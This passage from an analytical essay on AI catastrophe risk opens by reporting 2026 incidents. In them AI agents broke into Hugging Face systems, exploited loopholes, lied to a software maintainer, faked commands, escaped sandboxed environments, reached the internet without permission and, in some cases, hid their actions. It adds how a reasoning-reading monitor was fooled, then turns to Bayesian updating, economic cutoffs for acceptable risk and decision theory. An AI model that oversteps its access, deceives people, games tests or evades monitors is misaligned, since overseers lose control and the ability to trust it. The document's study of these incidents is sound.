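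A training experiment gives a better idea of what caused the improvement. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its training but then received more alignment exercises. Some of these were impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version with more exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave early forms of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training, which it did because it was unsure of their quality and its employees found the model more usable without them.

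In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit loopholes. It attacked in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. Both experiments suggest that at least some of this behaviour comes from training that developers can change. But because both used simulations, a model that recognised the test could have distorted the results.

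Safeguards can help even when the model is no safer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. It also calculated that its existing monitoring system, which it had not used in these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

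Some evidence also counts against the most frightening interpretation, that models are already secretly pursuing their own goals. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four somewhat older models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases. The lies to the software maintainer and the faked commands at OpenAI show that models do sometimes deceive, but in both cases the deception was aimed at completing the assigned task or scoring well on it.

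### How far the evidence should move a probability

Bayes' rule turns findings like these into a new probability. It multiplies the old odds of a catastrophe by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the findings are if the danger is real than if it is not:

new odds = old odds × P(findings | danger) / P(findings | no danger)

Someone who starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real has odds of 1 to 19. If the findings are three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 19, and the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14%.

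The factor of three is in dispute. If incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening when the danger is real, a reader who thinks they had a 30% chance when it is not gets the factor of three. Another reader might think they had an 80% chance even in a safe world, because any capable hacking system will cause accidents if people remove its safeguards and set it impossible tasks. That reader's estimate of the danger rises only from 5% to 5.6%. For a third reader, who thinks controllable AI would have had just a 5% chance of behaving this way, the estimate rises from 5% to 49%.

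Almost any theory can explain the incidents afterwards, so it is useful to check what people expected beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares expected training to produce systems that persistently pursue things their makers did not intend, which fits the incidents well. But they had also argued that good behaviour from current models would tell us little, and that limits how much they can now infer from bad behaviour. Suppose incidents had a 90% chance of occurring if their theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. A summer without incidents should then have lowered a 5% estimate that the theory is right to about 0.7%. Incidents could support the theory while their absence told us little only if they were unlikely either way, with chances of 3% and 1%, for example.

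Grace had expected smaller accidents to put customers off badly specified systems. If she is right, accidents are likely even in a safe world, so the ratio should be closer to one. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to stay in control of AI. They could reasonably reply that better isolation and monitoring, which are fairly conventional measures, would have prevented much of the harm. The size of the agents' collaboration is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is an ordinary technology.

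The attack also surprised one of its investigators, Ajeya Cotra of METR. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what she had wrongly assumed before she saw the records, including that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted to steal answers. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her surprise is a good reason for her to change her mind, but nobody has a way to measure how close an incident is to a takeover. She predicts more precisely that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be *able* to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.

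Agreeing on a likelihood ratio for the evidence would not bring the estimates of the two groups in the 2023 project closer together. A ratio of three would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned group's from 20% to 43%, more than doubling the gap in percentage points.

We also cannot apply the factor again for each new incident. Three independent findings, each with a ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a probability of 5% to 59%. But the 2026 incidents have a lot in common. They happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, often on tasks that the models could not solve as intended, and one outside partner built all the exercises behind Anthropic's four cases. Much of what we could have learned from the second and third incidents was therefore already visible in the first.

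### From small accidents to large ones

All these tests involved models that could not have taken over the world, so their relevance to superintelligence depends on how behaviour changes as models become more capable. The trend so far is mixed. In UK AISI's exercises, the share of runs in which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret because Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5 had held back mostly because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. Among Claude models, however, the rate fell sharply after Mythos 5, so greater capability does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

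Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but the underlying recklessness isn't confined to hacking. In simulated software and data tasks that Claude could not complete within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out of that environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Incidents involving current AI systems may be a poorer guide to catastrophe than small asteroids are to large ones, because a system that cheats recklessly may not be a lesser version of one that schemes patiently. The incidents are strong evidence that current training can produce reckless cheating. A patiently scheming system, if one is possible, would have good reason to avoid causing incidents that people could detect.

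Small accidents came before the attack on Hugging Face but did not prevent it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a METR report in May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. That month, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. Anthropic discovered one of its own incidents in August, seven months after it happened, and its checks before releasing Mythos 5 did not indicate misalignment this severe.

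Both companies called the larger incidents "warning shots" and added monitoring, and in late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. Such incidents can lower the risk if they lead to better safeguards, even as they raise people's estimates of how dangerous the technology would be without those safeguards.

Later warnings may be harder to see. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the package incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Cotra points out that the agents at OpenAI were not trying very hard to hide from people, and doubts that the next group will be so easy to catch.

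If she is right, a fall in reported incidents could be misleading. Suppose monitors catch 90% of clumsy misbehaviour and 10% of careful misbehaviour. Fifty clumsy cases would produce 45 reports. If models became more careful and misbehaved twice as often, the 100 careful cases would produce only 10 reports.

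## How much risk economic models say is acceptable

Someone who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether it is too high. Governments face the same question about road barriers and air pollution, and they answer it by putting a price on small changes in the chance of dying. In the United States this price, called the value of a statistical life, is about $10 million for each expected death prevented. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this method to AI that could make people much richer or kill everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, was looking for the highest risk worth taking, a cutoff like Bostrom's.

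### Wealth against survival

Jones compares money with survival on a common scale, utility, which measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. He sets the utility of being dead at zero. Spreading $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left gives $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

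The other main input is γ, which measures how fast extra wealth loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, only a quarter as much. (Bostrom's γ of 0.26 applied to extra years of life, so it isn't comparable.)

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because 1% of that value equals the 10% gain. A year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start, and more as people get richer. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With γ at 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but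 carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because 2% of six years' consumption is 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

The 40-year answer depends partly on Jones's assumption that the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of his paper, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With γ close to 1, this reduces the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

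Jones's fuller model includes ordinary growth from the start. People make a single choice between 2% growth forever and an AI that brings 10% growth but might kill everyone on the day they adopt it. He also considers an AI that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich, and one that halves the yearly death rate. The table gives his cutoffs for acceptable risk.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
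|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Economists mostly assume that γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and AI only makes people wealthier, Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% are both far above the acceptable risk.

### Why unlimited wealth buys so little

With γ at 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. It is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich, 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, and never more than 7. If the only alternative were to stay at today's level for ever, people should accept a risk *x* as long as (1 − *x*) × 7 > 6, which means any risk below one in seven.

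Ordinary growth would take people part of the way to 7 without any risk, so the cutoff is lower:

1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02) = 1/14 ≈ 7.1%.

The first 0.02 is the ordinary growth rate. The second is the rate at which future benefits lose value, half because of discounting and half because 1% of people die each year. Because the two are equal, ordinary growth is worth half as much as the sudden arrival of unlimited wealth.

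The ceiling of 7 is a strong assumption, because it means that nothing money could buy would ever make a year of life more than 17% better than an average American's is now. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure depression or invent pleasures we can't imagine will find that too low. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly predicted flat life satisfaction, which suggests the ceiling may be about right.

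A cutoff calculated for Americans also does not apply to everyone. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to take bigger risks for it. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, his formula gives a cutoff of 14% for someone who consumes half the American average and 29% for someone who consumes a quarter. Those figures assume that the poor would receive the new wealth, which is far from certain.

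In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find much lower cutoffs. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, they conclude that people should build transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The cutoff is this low mainly because they place such a high value on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, nearly 70 times Jones's value. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, their other settings give a cutoff of about 16%, so the 0.28% figure is a poor guide to policy.

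Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads will probably choose for everyone, and that their careers suggest they are unusually comfortable with risk. Even if the public's γ is 2, the people who decide may have a γ below 1.

### Longer lives

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, this raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. A second fortune adds little to the first, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first (apart from discounting). The value of a steady stream of good years is the value of one year divided by the rate at which future benefits fade. Halving the death rate lowers that rate from 2% to 1.5%, so even without any extra wealth the cutoff would be

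1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

Doubling life expectancy is a strong assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected American lives to be only about 12% longer in 2100 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. If AI lengthened lives by 12% in Jones's model, the cutoff for acceptable risk with γ at 2 and 10% growth would be about 10%. That is in the middle of the range of risk estimates given by people who expect a good outcome but worry about catastrophe.

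Jones's cutoffs, like Bostrom's 97%, apply to a choice between building AGI now and never building it, so someone whose risk estimate is below the cutoff might still do better to wait.

### Counting the people who come later

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers his discount rate so that, without AI, future benefits count for 0.55% less each year. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, the cutoff with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would now destroy a more valuable future and wealth could improve that future only slightly. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

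The 91% cutoff is sensitive to the numbers Jones chose. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. At his discount rate, future benefits then fade by only 0.05% a year instead of 0.55%, and that alone puts the cutoff at 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91%. If benefits faded half a percentage point faster in both cases, the cutoff would fall to about 50%. Jones also gives an example in which the same *number* of people is born each year. Doubling their life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high. Someone who thinks a larger population is no better in itself has no reason to accept either figure.

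Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people instinctively disagree. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could have more children and the population might eventually recover completely, which would be impossible after extinction. But the model assumes that births are always proportional to the population, so losing a tenth of people makes every later generation a tenth smaller too.

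Growiec and Prettner suggest that evolution may have shaped people's attitudes to risk. A family line can survive one person's death if that person has children, but it can't survive the death of everyone. The risks people take with their own lives may therefore be a bad guide to the risks humanity should take.

A stronger aversion to extinction lowers the cutoffs considerably. Suppose extinction carries an extra loss equal to the whole value of a future without AI. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff then falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If AI also halves the death rate, it falls from 29% to 17%.

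### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response, through reduced economic activity. At the same ratio, a 1% risk of death would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. Jones warns that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that people would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

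The value of a statistical life leads to larger sums. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. How much of that to spend depends on what the spending achieves. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, the best amount satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones tries a deliberately low value of 0.01. He multiplies it by a risk of 1% and by 180, the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and gets 1.8%.

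For his main estimate, he assumes a 1% risk that humanity goes extinct in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. In the model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

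### What the spending buys

The 15.8% answer seems to rest on a mistake about units, because the March 2025 draft appears to compare the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, so the spending would not be worth its cost.

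Counting all ten years, with Jones's other inputs unchanged, cuts the best amount to spend on a 1% risk to zero, because the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, so the best amount would also be zero in most of the runs in his main simulation, where the risk never exceeds 2%.

His argument also holds for people who think the risk is higher. If the cost is ten times as high, his answers for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% apply to risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should then be willing to spend 8.3% of GDP a year, and someone who puts it at 10% should be willing to spend 15.8%.

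These amounts are only as reliable as the assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk, which Jones chose without any data. A simpler test is to calculate how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, it has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk, but less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. Under Jones's assumptions, the spending would remove about a thirtieth of the risk, which is enough if the risk is 10% but not if it is 1%.

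The first dollars spent may do much more than he assumes. In his model, the first billion is barely more effective than the hundredth, but people normally fund the most promising projects first. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. At $10 million a life, a $1 billion programme would be worthwhile for the United States alone if it saved 100 lives in expectation, which would require lowering the risk of extinction by three in ten million. Even that reduction isn't guaranteed, since money can't reduce the risk much if nobody knows which research would help. But spending $1 billion is still far easier to justify than spending 15.8% of GDP.

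All these calculations count only people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind. They think governments should not rely on the argument from the enormous number of possible future people, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for slightly better odds of survival, and a democratic government could not adopt it.

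A government can justify a good deal of precaution without mentioning future generations, particularly if it thinks the risk is 5% or 10%. At lower risks, the answer can depend on whether future people are counted. Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, whose members each have twice as much life ahead as the average person alive today. With ten years of costs included, this raises the best amount to spend on a 1% risk from nothing to about 5% of GDP.

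### Harm that people cannot undo

In Jones's first paper, much of the caution comes from γ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that people can have good reason to go slowly even if they are not averse to risk. In their model, a new technology that raises growth may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to stop using it. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 4%.

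The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology in a few industries first and spread it faster as confidence grows. The prospect of faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. When most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay also loses only a small part of them. Private companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry or, failing that, a temporary ban in the industries where it could do most harm.

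Their result depends on people learning about the danger just as quickly when few industries use the technology as when many do. If only widespread use reveals the problem, people learn much less by holding back. One way around this is to run deliberate tests. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a trial in a restricted setting, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone fall short because regulators cannot see how dangerous developers believe their own systems to be. Such a trial is useful only if the system can't escape, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in isolated environments.

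Caution also has drawbacks. Gans (2024) mentions a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after their makers faced a possible extension of their legal liability.

### Growing past the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology down can make extinction more likely. Suppose humanity is passing through a stage of development that carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 9.5% if the stage lasts 100 years, but about 4.9% if it lasts 50. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would never end.

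They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In their model, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls as safety spending catches up. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. In their main example, though, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of long-run survival only from 65% to a little under 66%.

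This reasoning applies to dangers that last as long as a technology is around, such as the ability to engineer a plague, but not to dangers that come from taking a particular step. In Jones's models the risk comes from switching on the AI, and doing so five years earlier doesn't make it smaller. The fear that people will lose control of the first superintelligence is mostly about this second kind of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that, for such dangers, moving faster might make no difference or even do harm.

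They also assume that governments will choose sensible safety policies, though they note that Shulman and Thornley consider present policies far from the best. They argue for speeding up technology as a whole. If AI companies speed up but research on controlling AI does not, people will reach the dangerous step sooner and know less about how to survive it.

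## Rules for choosing when the worst case is extreme or its probability unknown

Jones and the other economists all recommend the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of rational choice, but lists unbounded values, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk among the main challenges to it. All three arise when the worst outcome is everyone's death.

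### One choice under several rules

Suppose a government can build AGI now, build it after a delay for safety research, or never build it. Success now is worth 100, success after the delay 90, a world without AGI 20, and catastrophe 0. Building now causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, which the government doesn't know, and the delay halves that probability.

| Situation | Build now | Delay | Never build |
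|---|---|---|---|
| Building now would succeed | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Building now would fail, but the delay would prevent the failure | 0 | 90 | 20 |
| Building would fail either way | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The expected value of building now is 100 × (1 − *p*), and that of delay is 90 × (1 − *p*/2). Delay is better once

90 − 45*p* > 100 − 100*p*, or *p* > 10/55 ≈ 18%.

Never building cannot be the best option here, because even if building now were certain to fail, delay would still have a one-in-two chance of success and an expected value of 45.

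This result depends heavily on the share of failures the delay prevents. Delaying would be better than building now at any risk above 11% if it prevented nine-tenths of the failures, but only at a risk above 53% if it prevented a tenth.

A risk-averse government could use the square roots of these values as its utilities, so that 100 counts as 10 and 90 as about 9.5. Delay is then better once *p* exceeds about 10%. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which leaves the values alone and adjusts the probabilities instead. If the government squares the probability of success before multiplying, it gets the same threshold.

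Maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, needs no probabilities. The worst case is 0 for building now, 0 for delay and 20 for never building, so maximin selects never building whether *p* is 90% or one in a billion. But if never building is impossible, perhaps because a rival will go ahead anyway, maximin ranks the other two options equally, even though delay is only half as likely as building now to end in catastrophe.

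Minimax regret also works without probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same situation, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Between building now and delay, the largest regrets are 90 and 10, so delay is better. If never building is also an option, the largest regrets are 90 for building now, 20 for delay and 80 for never building, so delay is still best.

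| Rule | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Build now | Build now | Delay |
| Square-root utility | Build now | Delay | Delay |
| Maximin | Never build | Never build | Never build |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Delay | Delay |

Minimax regret looks sensible in this table, but it would favour delay even if delay prevented only one failure in a million. It can also reverse the order of two options when a third becomes available. If the government can only build now or never build, the largest regret is 20 for building now and 80 for never building, so the rule favours building now. If the government can also delay, the largest regret for building now rises to 90, and the rule ranks never building above it.

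A compromise is to use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value in that range. If *p* could be anything from 1% to 50%, the lowest expected values are 50 for building now, 67.5 for delay and 20 for never building. A government using this rule would prefer delay to building now whenever the top of its range was above 18%. It would have to decide which estimates were credible, but it would not need a precise one.

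### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

One problem with expected value is that an outcome that almost certainly won't happen can dominate the calculation. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so he hands over his wallet.

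In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. The same kind of argument works with threats as well as promises. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as including the claim that, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some much greater disaster is even worse. A fanatic in this sense might have to give up every benefit of AI to avoid a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of disaster, if the disaster were terrible enough.

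Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest a way to escape the problem without giving up expected value. They compare it to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might punish the belief the first one rewards. Similarly, some other magician might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, so the tiny probabilities could cancel out. This is a good answer to a stranger who claims to have magic powers, but it is less convincing about AI, because people have described in some detail how building it could lead to extinction, and there may be no equally plausible story on the other side.

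The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* summarises Monton's argument as "YOLO" ("you only live once"). Choosing the highest expected value tends to work out well over a huge number of gambles, but one person doesn't live long enough for the rare wins and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and averages are much more reliable across that many choices.

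When many people are each deciding whether to take a small risk of extinction, their number is a reason to take that risk more seriously. These risks add up across laboratories, just as they do over many AI releases, so laboratories that each ignore their own share could together cause a disaster.

It is also hard to say what counts as a small probability. A 1% risk from AI might consist of a million detailed scenarios, none likelier than one in 100 million. Someone could dismiss each scenario and conclude that there was no risk. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises this kind of problem for views like Monton's, since a gamble can consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore. Beckstead and Thomas suggest grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are, and using the most extreme ones only to break ties. That avoids the problem with the million scenarios, but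 they find the revised rule implausible for other reasons.

Their main argument is a paradox. On your deathbed you receive a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that your ticket works is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

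Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing such gambles has a serious drawback. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a far greater one. A *timid* theory implies that sometimes no increase in the prize can make up for a slightly lower probability of winning it. For example, it might rank a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A similar choice arises for losses.

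Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, someone can spend $2,000 on preventing a death from malaria or on research with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. His own intuition favours saving the life, but he thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept that remote events nobody can affect, even events in ancient Egypt, can change which choice is better today.

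That consequence is awkward, but fanaticism has one that is at least as bad. Beckstead and Thomas point out that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite benefit. A government that consistently followed such a theory would have to spend its time comparing scenarios with infinite rewards, and would have little reason to think about AI safety unless AI played a part in one of them.

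### Why a 5% risk is different

These puzzles don't affect someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash as about 1 in 100, and people who wear seat belts because of those odds are not fanatics. A 5% risk is five times as high. It also means 415 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the case for reducing it doesn't depend on enormous numbers of future people.

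With a risk of one in 10 million, the expected toll is 830 deaths. At the US value of $10 million per life, eliminating that risk would be worth $8.3 billion. That sum could pay for a good deal of safety research but would hardly justify giving up AGI. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Including them raises the expected toll to a billion deaths, and the decision then depends on how much weight to give a one-in-10-million chance of such a loss.

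Häggström considers a similar case, in which GPT-5 has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That would mean 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but would not call the release morally forbidden on that basis alone, because he thinks the calculation comes too close to Pascal's wager. He has also come to see arguments about the distant future as an impractical detour, since AI might kill people alive now.

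What matters for a decision is how much it would *change* the risk. A government that could cut a 5% risk to 4% is dealing with ordinary probabilities. A donor who has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe is closer to Pascal's position, even if the catastrophe itself is quite likely. (Counting only the living, that chance is still worth about eight lives, so the donation may be a good one anyway.)

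### Whether saving the future is worth so much

Some people who think the risk is high also believe that reducing it is worth vastly more than any other good cause, because so many future lives depend on it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt, thinks these beliefs conflict. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that pessimism about the risk usually weakens the argument for acting, though people often assume it strengthens it (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, 2023).

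In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The future is then worth *v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*. That is only 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century, but 999*v* if it is 0.1%. Surviving this century secures the century itself and the future after it, together worth *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

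*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, *v*, whatever the initial risk. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 5*v* if every century carries a 0.2% risk, but only 0.05*v* if every century carries a 20% risk, because the people saved will probably face another catastrophe before long.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom had claimed that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The calculation multiplies 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁶ future people, assuming that humanity will survive for a billion years if it avoids the catastrophe. But to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million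 in every century. Many of the same people estimate this century's risk at 15% to 20%, which is roughly 100,000 times higher.

Another of Thorstad's examples is a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from engineered diseases by 1%. The original estimate, for a risk of 2% per century, was that the programme would cost about 12 cents per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best work on global health.

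Thorstad allows one main exception. If the risk is high now but will soon become very low, getting through the dangerous period is worth a great deal. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. (The paper's text gives 160 centuries, but its table and formula give 16.) If the 20% risk lasts for 20 centuries instead of two, the value falls to 0.4 centuries.

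He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, but he sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect a single transition that humanity either survives or does not. If the transition carries a 20% risk and each later century carries 0.1%, removing a tenth of the transition risk is worth about 20 centuries. The 0.1% figure is only a guess about a world with superintelligence, and if the later risk is 1%, the value falls to about two centuries.

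Uncertainty about the risk in later centuries also raises the value of surviving this one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to consider survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. If there is a 90% chance that later centuries each carry a 20% extinction risk, and a 10% chance that they each carry a 0.01% risk, then surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries on average. Almost all of that value comes from the optimistic case, whose 10% probability is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments.

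Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that nothing else matters compared with preventing extinction, but not the case for protecting people alive today. Cutting a 20% extinction risk by a tenth, to 18%, would still prevent 166 million expected deaths.

### The dismal theorem

When nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be, the expected loss may have no limit. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind about climate change, known as the dismal theorem. It depends on how quickly the probability of an outcome falls as the outcome becomes more extreme. The probability falls much more slowly in a *fat-tailed* distribution than on a bell curve. On a bell curve whose spread is known, the chance of a result more than six standard deviations below the average is about one in a billion. If people have to estimate the spread from three observations, the chance of a result below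 the average by more than six times their estimate is about one in 200.

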